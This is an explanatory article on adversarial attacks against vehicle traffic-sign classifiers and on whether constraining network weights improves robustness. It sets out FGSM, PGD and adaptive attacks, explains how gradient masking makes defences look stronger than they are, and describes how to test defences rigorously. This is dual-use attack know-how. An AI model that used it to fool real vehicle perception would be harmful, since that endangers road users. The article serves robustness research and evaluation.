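# Can constraining a neural network's weights make vehicle image classifiers harder to fool?

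## What does a vehicle's image classifier do, and how can its input be manipulated?

A vehicle image classifier is a program that takes a picture from a car's camera and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 30". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. These networks are very accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make them give a wrong label by changing a picture slightly in the right places, without a person noticing anything odd. Researchers have proposed many ways to make classifiers harder to fool. One group of these, called weight constraints, restricts the weights.

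### From camera image to class label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue brightness. Software usually divides these by 255 so they range from 0 to 1. A cropped picture of a traffic sign, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

One example is a small network from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on explaining how networks work internally. It classifies pictures from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection with 43 classes of sign and, according to *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), 39,209 training images. The first layer slides 16 filters over the picture. Each filter has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each of the three colours, or 27 weights in all. At each position,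 the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and adds another learned number, the bias.

Suppose a 3×3 filter for a single colour has −1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and +1s in the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch with pixel values of 50 on the left and 200 on the right, the output is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, such as the side of a pale sign against dark trees. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to design the filter by hand.

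One filter's outputs across the whole picture form a new grid, called a feature map. The network then passes every number in the map through an activation function. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Without this step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The second layer slides 32 filters over the first layer's 16 maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and curves. This stage produces 2,048 numbers. Two more layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output, turn those into 128 numbers and then into 43 scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. A network that slides filters over a picture like this is called a convolutional network.

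| Layer | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| 16 filters, 3 × 3, over 3 colours | 432 | 16 |
| 32 filters, 3 × 3, over 16 maps | 4,608 | 32 |
| 2,048 numbers to 128 | 262,144 | 128 |
| 128 numbers to 43 scores | 5,504 | 43 |

This network has 272,907 parameters, which are its weights and biases. About 96% of them are in the third layer. The filters account for less than 2% because each filter uses the same few weights at every position. Networks used in practice are larger. The sign classifier in *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026), a driver-assistance system for Pakistani roads, has 2.54 million parameters and still counts as lightweight.

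A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. If "stop" scores 9, the runner-up 6 and all other classes far less, the softmax gives "stop" about 95%. The gap of 3 between the top two scores is the margin, and an attacker who wants a wrong label has to push it below zero. Training uses the same probabilities to calculate a loss for each picture, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct label. This loss is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

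Accuracy on unaltered test images (clean accuracy) is high. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) lists 99.46% on GTSRB for a 2012 network and 99.71% for a 2018 network. Such figures hold for images that resemble the training images. The Pakistani system scored 97.83% on its test set but 93.1% on a further set of images, without any attack.

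### Classification, detection and the driving decision

A classifier of this kind identifies which of 43 signs an image shows. The sign must already have been found and cropped from the camera frame. A detector finds signs and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Some networks do both jobs, such as the one in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, which has one output stage for the coordinates of the box and another for the class. The two jobs can fail separately. A classifier can misread a sign, while a detector can miss an object or report one that does not exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), considers detectors harder to attack because the attacker has to defeat many overlapping boxes of different sizes at once.

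In the scheme Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, perception software produces a list of objects with their positions, speeds and labels. Planning software uses that list to compute a short path, which the car follows using its throttle, steering and brakes.

Researchers differ in emphasis on how far a wrong label carries through this chain. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, stress that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so errors can grow from one stage to the next. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, because the error must survive comparison with other sensors and, for many attacks, persist over many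 frames.

The effect of fooling an image classifier depends heavily on the car's sensors. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar (laser ranging) for Tesla, and 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo. In their breakdown of what each sensor is for, however, only the camera reads traffic signs, so extra sensors are likely to help more with a missed pedestrian than with a misread speed limit. The rate at which an attack fools a classifier measures only one component, so it is weak evidence about crashes on its own.

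### Adversarial and spoofed inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier give a wrong answer. NIST calls such an attempt an evasion attack and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier's training. A spoofed input is a scene or camera signal altered to show the classifier something that is not there or to hide something that is there.

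The categories overlap, but the difference matters for weight constraints. A person still reads an adversarial stop sign as "stop" and only the network misclassifies it, so a better network could in principle get it right. If someone shows a speed-limit sign on a roadside electronic display, however, a classifier that outputs "speed limit" has classified the image correctly. The car is still fooled, because the sign has no legal force, and constraining the weights of a single-image classifier won't enable it to detect that.

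Vehicle cameras can be attacked in many ways. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) sorts 48 studies of attacks on cameras and other sensors, from 2019 to 2025, into 20 methods. In 41 of the studies, the attacker manipulates what the sensor takes in without altering the software behind it. For cameras, Gupta and Passerone describe printed patches that hide a car from a detector, dirt-like road patterns that pull lane-keeping to one side, phantom pedestrians on electronic displays, and signs altered with stickers, light or shadow. Lasers and sound waves can also disturb the camera itself. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes a digital attack that intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes it, which would let an attacker edit individual pixels. Gupta and Passerone say camera attacks require little skill, since a printed patch and a line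 of sight can be enough, whereas attacking lidar requires a calibrated laser. The evidence for these attacks is limited, because most of the studies that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed used recorded data or simulation and only some tested the attack physically.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

To compare classifiers, researchers need a rule for how much the attacker may change. They write the altered picture as x + δ, where x is the original and δ, the perturbation, is the list of changes to all its numbers. A norm condenses δ into one number for its size. Two norms dominate:

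‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the test allows. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the permitted images as a ball of radius ε around the original.

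A common choice is ε = 8/255 in l∞. The attacker may then change all 3,072 red, green and blue values in the small sign picture at once, raising or lowering each by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Values cannot go below 0, so a value of 3 can only end up between 0 and 11. A viewer may see faint grain or notice no change.

The l∞ and l2 norms allow different changes. If every value in the sign picture moves by the full l∞ budget of 8/255, the l2 norm of the change is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same l∞ budget allows an l2 norm of about 12.2, so an l2 budget means little without the image size. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker shift one value by half its range, or shift every value in the sign picture by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

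Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when all changes to an image are smaller than the precision of the file. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255. A budget of 8/255 exceeds that precision, so the reason for ignoring these larger changes is that people would still read the sign correctly. The l∞ norm is only a stand-in for human perception. A small black sticker on a white sign exceeds the l∞ budget many times over, though no driver would mistake the sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who made l∞ their main test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, say that finding better measures of visual similarity remains an important task.

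### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's structure and weights. NIST counts adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, as white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works from its outputs. If the network reveals its confidence scores, the attacker can use repeated queries to estimate which changes lower the correct label's score. If it reveals only the final label, the attacker can still search for the point where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

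A transfer attack requires no queries to the target to build adversarial inputs. The attacker trains a substitute network for the same task, builds the inputs against that network, and then tries them on the target. This often works because networks trained on similar tasks tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

Gray-box attacks fall between the two extremes, but the term has no settled meaning. NIST applies it, for example, to attacks in which the attacker knows the network's structure but not its weights. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) uses it for attacks in which the attacker knows the network and its weights but not the defence.

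Carmakers do not publish their classifiers' weights, so a white-box attacker would first have to obtain them. But the same software runs in many vehicles, and Gupta and Passerone point out that an attacker who extracts a model once can reuse it against all of them. White-box tests are also useful to safety engineers because they come closest to the worst case.

### Two standard attacks: FGSM and PGD

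Training changes the weights so that the loss falls. The basic white-box attack runs the same machinery the other way: it holds the weights fixed and changes the picture so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It has one number for each pixel value, which is positive if raising that value slightly would raise the loss and negative if it would lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, however small the gradient is. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient is positive and 112 if it is negative.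 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a final step that sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255.

FGSM treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line, and under that assumption no other change within the l∞ budget does more damage. On pictures of handwritten digits, with a generous budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a real network the loss curves, so a single long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

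xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget around the original picture back to the edge of that budget. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. For small colour photographs, they take 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (out of 255), so a value can reach the limit after about four steps and the remaining steps can adjust it. Both attacks also have a targeted form, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should give.

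Traffic-sign networks are vulnerable to both FGSM and PGD. In an example from Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, a stop sign altered by either attack still looks like a stop sign, but their classifier labels it a merge sign.

The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show most clearly how much the choice of attack matters. CIFAR-10 is a general benchmark of small photographs of animals and vehicles, not driving images. The network in the table had already undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarial inputs. The attack budget is 8/255 in l∞.

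| Attack | Network used to build the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

A tester who tried only the last attack would conclude that the network was almost immune, even though it fails on more than half of the images when 20 steps of PGD are run on the network itself. To defend PGD as a benchmark, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. Because the final losses were all similar, they conjecture that no attacker who relies only on gradients will do much better. Later tests, such as the AutoAttack suite, add other attacks.

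### Four ways to constrain the weights

All of these attacks exploit how the weights turn a change in the picture into a change in the scores. A weight constraint is any rule the designer imposes on the weights during or after training. These rules fall into four families.

- Limits on size or amplification keep the weights small, or cap the factor by which a layer can enlarge a change in its input.
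- Removal, or pruning, sets chosen weights or whole filters to zero.
- Restricted values allow each weight only a few settings. In a binary network every weight is +1 or −1, and *A Low-cost and Ultra-lightweight Binary Neural Network for Traffic Signal Recognition* (2025) reports 97.64% clean accuracy on GTSRB for a network of this type.
- Shared values force several weights to be equal or to follow a common pattern. Every convolutional network does this already when it reuses a filter across the picture, and some designs go further and reuse it in rotated copies.

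Designers impose a constraint strictly or softly. A strict constraint always holds: after each training step, for example, the computer scales down any layer that exceeds its cap. Binary weights and shared filters are usually strict in this sense, because the finished network has no way to break the rule. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, so that training weighs the rule against accuracy. The classic case is L1 weight decay, which minimises

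J(θ, x, y) + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights and λ sets the price of large ones. That price can be hard to get right. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied this penalty to the first layer of a digit classifier, a λ of 0.0025 was already too high and left the network with more than 5% errors on its own training images. Lower values let it train properly but brought no benefit on new images. A soft penalty also promises nothing about any particular weight once training has ended, so a proof that the network cannot amplify a change beyond some factor has to rest on a strict cap or on measurements of the finished weights.

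## How is robustness measured, and how can a measurement mislead?

A classifier's robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that it labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change within ε. There are too many possible changes to test them all. Even a budget of one brightness step lets each of the 3,072 values in the small sign picture rise, fall or stay the same, which allows up to 3^3,072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. Researchers therefore search for a harmful change with an attack, or try to prove that none exists. An attack can miss harmful changes, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high. With a proof it may be too low, because the proof can fail for images that are in fact safe.

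The experiments that revealed these errors used handwritten digits (MNIST) and general photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), not driving images. The same reasoning applies to traffic signs, but the percentages may differ.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Most papers report robust accuracy as the share of images that a network still labels correctly under one particular attack. This is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because other attacks may fool it on more images.

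A minimum-norm attack searches, image by image, for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of fixing ε in advance. A smaller change than the one it finds may exist, so the result is again an upper bound, this time on a distance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use these distances to plot the share of images that withstand the attack at each ε. Two networks' curves can cross, so the network that is more robust at one ε may be less robust at another. When they moved ε away from the value that a public leaderboard uses, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking under the l2 norm. A gain from a weight constraint at a single ε is therefore weak evidence of a general gain.

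A certificate is a radius around an image within which the network's answer provably cannot change. For some networks, it can be calculated from the margin (the gap between the top two class scores) and the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network also labels correctly. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a low value may mean that the network is fragile or that the proof is too loose to show how robust it is.

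A solver can sometimes give the exact answer. It treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities and looks for a picture within the budget that gets a different label. If a complete solver finishes, it has either found such a picture or proved that none exists. Once the solver fixes whether each ReLU blocks its input or passes it on, the rest of the problem is linear and easy, but there can be far too many combinations to try them all. If a ReLU follows each of the 128 numbers in the third layer of the small sign network, that layer alone allows 2^128 combinations, or about 3 × 10^38. Solvers avoid trying most of them, but Brau and colleagues note that the full problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

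A robustness measurement depends on which values the solver perturbs. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one handwritten 6 by perturbing the features that the network's filters had computed from the image. Their solver found no counterexample within 0.2 of the original feature values, but at 0.3 it found one that the network labelled 5. The 0.2 is therefore not a limit on changes to the image's pixels.

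A CLEVER score can look like a certificate, but it is only an estimate and guarantees nothing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calculates it by sampling batches of random points near the image and measuring how steeply the margin changes at each point. It then fits a statistical distribution to the steepest slope from each batch to estimate the steepest slope anywhere nearby. The score is the margin divided by that estimate. With a margin of 3 and an estimated slope of 6 per unit of change, the score is 0.5. If the sample missed a point where the slope is 30, a change as small as 0.1 might be enough to alter the label.

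Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple counterexample that adds a step in front of a fragile network to round every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The output then changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every point, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust even though it is about as fragile as before. A follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), addresses networks with such rounding steps, but the score remains an estimate.

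| Measure | What it reports | Relation to true robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under an attack | Share of images still correct under that attack | Upper bound |
| Minimum-norm attack | Smallest harmful change found | Upper bound |
| Certified accuracy | Share of images correct with a proof | Lower bound |
| Complete solver | A proof or a counterexample | Exact, if it finishes |
| CLEVER | Estimated safe distance | Neither bound |

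### A worked example with 1,000 images

Suppose a tester runs a sign classifier on 1,000 pictures with one fixed budget and gets the following (invented) results.

| Test | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| No attack | 960 |
| FGSM | 620 |
| FGSM and PGD | 470 |
| FGSM, PGD and a gradient-free attack | 440 |
| Certificate | 290 |

Clean accuracy is 96%, and the 40 pictures the network gets wrong without any attack count as failures in every row. When the tester runs several attacks, a picture counts as robust only if all of them fail. The gradient-free attack fools the network on 30 pictures where the other two failed, so the upper bound on robust accuracy falls from 47% to 44%. The certificate gives a lower bound of 29%.

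True robust accuracy on these pictures lies between 29% and 44%, because for the remaining 150, nobody has found a harmful change or proved that there is none. If a solver then proves 60 of them safe, finds counterexamples for 70 and runs out of time on 20, the range narrows to between 35% and 37%.

These bounds hold only for the 1,000 pictures, not for signs in general. A different random sample of the same size could easily move a figure of 44% by 3 points either way, so a gap of 2 points between two networks may be due to chance.

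### How gradient masking works

FGSM and PGD fail when the gradient they follow is zero, random or misleading, even if there are changes to the image that would fool the classifier. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen unintentionally. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

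The simplest kind needs only large scores. With z for a class's score, p for its probability and y for the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇ₓ J = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓ z_y + Σ p_i · ∇ₓ z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Take the stop sign with a score of 9 for "stop" and 6 for the runner-up, and multiply every score by 40. The network gives the same label to every picture as before. But the margin has grown from 3 to 120, and the runner-up's probability is now about 10^−52. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot hold a number that small and stores 0, while the probability of "stop" becomes exactly 1. Every term in the formula is then zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the picture where it was and reports that the network withstood the attack.

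Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant was enough to make the PGD attack effective.

Weight constraints can change the scale of the scores as a side effect. Trained weights are typically small, so a network whose weights are all +1 or −1 produces larger signals. In one test in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017), such a network's scores were about four times as large as an ordinary network's. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested how this affects an attack, using 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.00%, while a binary-weight network kept 26.98%.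 When they rescaled the scores before computing the gradient, which changes no label, the binary network also fell to 0.00%, so its apparent gain had come entirely from the failure of the attack. The same happened with four other network designs, whose apparent robust accuracy had ranged from 9% to 47%.

Scores that are too small can also mislead, which matters for constraints that shrink the weights. When Gupta and Ajanthan divided the scores of an adversarially trained network by ten before attacking, accuracy under PGD rose from 48.73% to 61.27%. The formula suggests that this happens because, when the probabilities are nearly equal, the attack pushes towards all wrong classes at once instead of concentrating on the closest one.

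Rounding the signals between layers is another cause of masking, because it makes the output change in jumps, so a tiny change in the picture usually has no effect. Rounding only the weights does not cause these jumps, since the weights stay fixed during an attack and only the picture changes. This fits the finding in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) that rounded signals caused masking and that rounded weights alone brought no apparent robustness. Athalye and colleagues get around rounding by running the network unchanged but replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when they compute the gradient.

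Random weights mask the gradient differently. A defence called Parametric Noise Injection adds fresh noise to the weights each time the network runs, so each attack step follows the gradient of a slightly different network. An attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, applied it to adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with ε = 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the noisy network kept 60.60% accuracy, against 50.94% for the same design without noise. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, which showed that the noise had made the network easier to fool.

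### Checks that expose masking

Several checks can show that an attack is failing for the wrong reason.

- More steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps, the first attack had not finished. If many steps do no better than one, the gradient is probably misleading.
- Gradient-free attacks. A white-box attacker also has the gradient, so an attack that does better with the network's outputs alone points to a useless gradient.
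- Transfer attacks. Inputs built on another network should do less damage than a direct attack. In *Defensive Quantization* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network with 2-bit quantisation kept 71.03% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 61.57% under a black-box one, a clear sign of masking.
- A growing budget. With ε = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, which the network can label correctly for at most one class. An untargeted attack with an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero.

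Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a digit classifier that failed the last check in its designers' own evaluation because attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.5 did not reduce its accuracy to 0%. They also warn against relying on transfer attacks, which typically succeed less than half the time and so cannot refute a claim of 40% robust accuracy.

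Passing the checks for gradient masking is weak evidence that a defense is free of it. Gupta and Ajanthan found masking in their binary networks when they varied the number of attack steps and when they tried transfer attacks, but not when they enlarged the perturbation budget. Parametric Noise Injection showed none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, yet its apparent gain came from masking.

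### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack by hand. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

1. The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss.
2. The second uses the same search but aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with a different loss. In its basic form, this loss divides the gap between the correct class and its closest rival by the gap between the first and third scores. With scores of 9, 6 and 1, the ratio is 3/8. Multiplying all scores by 40 leaves it at 3/8, so large scores no longer hide the gradient.
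3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, is gradient-free. It changes random square areas of the picture and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than a conclusive one.

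Testing a quantised network with only general attacks can overstate its robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network with binary weights and binary signals, Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled attack reduced accuracy to 0.03%, while self-adjusting PGD with the ratio loss reduced it to 6.32% and Square Attack to 21.45%. Gupta and Ajanthan had fitted their attack to the network's actual weakness, and it found harmful changes that each of the two general methods missed.

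Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 published defences with adaptive attacks and weakened all of them, although almost all had already undergone some adaptive evaluation. One of the defences, *EMPIR* (2020), restricts weights in two of the three networks whose votes it combines: one is ordinary, one has 4-bit weights and one has 2-bit weights. The two restricted networks also use 2-bit signals. *EMPIR* reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, and cut accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of that budget.

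Breaking another of the 13, an ensemble trained to give diverse answers, took little more than careful use of existing tools. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Each row adds to the attack in the row before.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
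| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second, different kind of attack | 5% |
| Repeated runs of the second attack | 0% |

AutoAttack itself can fail badly when a defence changes what counts as a wrong answer. In a dummy-class defence, a ten-class network has 20 outputs, one for each real class and one for its dummy partner. Training steers clean images to the real class and adversarial ones to the dummy partner. In use, the software converts a dummy answer back to the real class. A standard attack lowers the real class's score until another output wins, and the easiest output to raise is usually the dummy partner. This meets the attack's success criterion, but the converted label is still correct.

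*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss that pushes down both outputs at once, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one dummy-class defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack's roughly 4,900 steps, but 32.01% under 100 steps of DAWA and 29.52% under 1,000. Two other dummy-class defences dropped from 57.18% under AutoAttack to 31.32% under DAWA, and from 50.18% to 39.83%. The first defence may even reduce robustness, since Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained network, which had no dummy classes, kept about 47% at the same ε. However, the two teams trained and attacked their networks differently.

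Language models are starting to automate adaptive attacks, which take skilled labour and which Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 could not be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found that agents built on language models could break 13% to 21% of real published defences without human help. The share is probably higher now, because language models have improved greatly since then. Automation should reduce the labour needed to test a new weight constraint properly, and make it harder to excuse an evaluation that stops at PGD.

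### Comparing a constrained with an unconstrained network

Even a sound attack cannot show that a constraint helped if the constrained and unconstrained networks differ in other ways. The tester should also attack both equally hard, using the strongest attack they can devise against each network, which may mean using different attacks.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and raising one often lowers the other. In the test by Popovic and colleagues, the noise raised clean accuracy from 78.12% to 82.02% while true robustness fell. Training on weaker attacks, without noise, could produce a similar trade-off. A fair comparison either adjusts the networks until their clean accuracy matches or reports both accuracies for several strengths of the constraint.

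Both networks also need the same training images and the same adversarial training, if any. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, binary weights appeared to beat full-precision weights by 27 points with ordinary training and standard PGD. But when they gave both kinds of network the same adversarial training and used the strongest of their attacks on each, the full-precision network did better, keeping 47.17% accuracy while three kinds of binary network kept between 39.34% and 42.14%.

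Unequal tuning effort is easier to overlook. A constraint usually has a setting to choose, such as the penalty λ or the share of weights to remove. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings, and chance moves each result by about one point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than average. If the unconstrained network gets only one try, that difference looks like a benefit of the constraint. The remedy is to give both networks the same number of tries, choose each one's best setting on a separate set of images, and use the test images only once.

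Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, so the tester should train each version several times and report the spread. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label for training, compares its methods in pairs over six seeds and warns that repeated predictions on the same images are not independent. Six runs on 5,000 images are therefore not equivalent to a test on 30,000. The paper's attack budget was also poorly suited to comparing robustness, because each network classified at most one of the 5,000 images correctly under attack. Scores this close to zero cannot show which network is more robust, but testing with a smaller ε or reporting the whole curve might.

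## Why might constraining the weights help?

The basic argument for weight constraints is that a change to a picture can only affect the classifier's scores through the weights, so smaller or fewer weights should reduce its effect. The argument is weakened because the same weights also produce the margin, the gap that an attacker has to close. The experiments in this section used handwritten digits, general photographs and artificial data, not driving images.

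### A classifier with one layer

Take a classifier that only decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. It answers "stop" if the weighted sum of the pixel values, plus a bias, is positive. This total is then also the margin. FGSM, the most damaging l∞ attack on such a linear classifier, lowers the total by as much as the budget ε allows:

largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 3,072 pixel values, weights that are all 0.01 in size and ε = 8/255, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although each pixel value contributes only 0.0003. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the shift grows with the number of inputs while the l∞ size of the change stays the same. For a 224 × 224-pixel picture, the same weights and ε give a shift of 47. Random noise causes a much smaller shift because most of the contributions cancel. If every value in the small picture moved up or down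 by 8/255 at random, the total would typically shift by about 0.02.

Setting half the weights to zero halves the attacker's shift to 0.48, but it may also reduce the margin. The table uses invented margins to show what can happen to one picture with a margin of 1.2.

| Weights removed | Margin | Shift at 8/255 | Budget needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.96 | 10/255 |
| Half, contributing little to the margin | 1.1 | 0.48 | 18/255 |
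| Half, contributing as much as the rest | 0.6 | 0.48 | 10/255 |
| Half, contributing more than the rest | 0.4 | 0.48 | 7/255 |

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) give an example of weights that contribute little to classification. Their classifier tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and the pixels near the border are almost always blank in both. A binary network must still give each of these pixels a weight of +1 or −1, and an attacker can exploit those weights. Galloway et al. argue that removing these connections, or allowing a weight of zero, would make the classifier more robust.

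Whether removing weights helps also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Under an l2 budget, the largest shift is ε times the square root of the summed squares of the weights. In the third row of the table, removing half the weights leaves the required l∞ budget unchanged but cuts the l2 budget from about 2.2 to 1.5. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reaches a matching result for linear classifiers in general. Sparse weights can help against l∞ attacks, but the best weights against l2 attacks follow the difference between the average images of the two classes, and this difference need not be sparse.

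### Amplification through many layers

In a deeper network, each layer can amplify the change from the layer before. The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change, measured in l2. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. For ten layers, this bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, if each layer's largest singular value is 1.5, and 1 if each is 1.

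Brau and colleagues give the resulting certified radius for l2 changes as the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant. With a margin of 3, lowering the constant from 58 to 1 raises the radius from 0.04 to 2.1. Designers can cap the constant during training, but the margin may not stay at 3.

The product bound is usually far too high for an ordinary trained network. One reason, explained in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022), is that each layer reaches its maximum stretch in only one direction. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. The product bound is 4, but without a ReLU in between, the two layers together leave every change at its original size.

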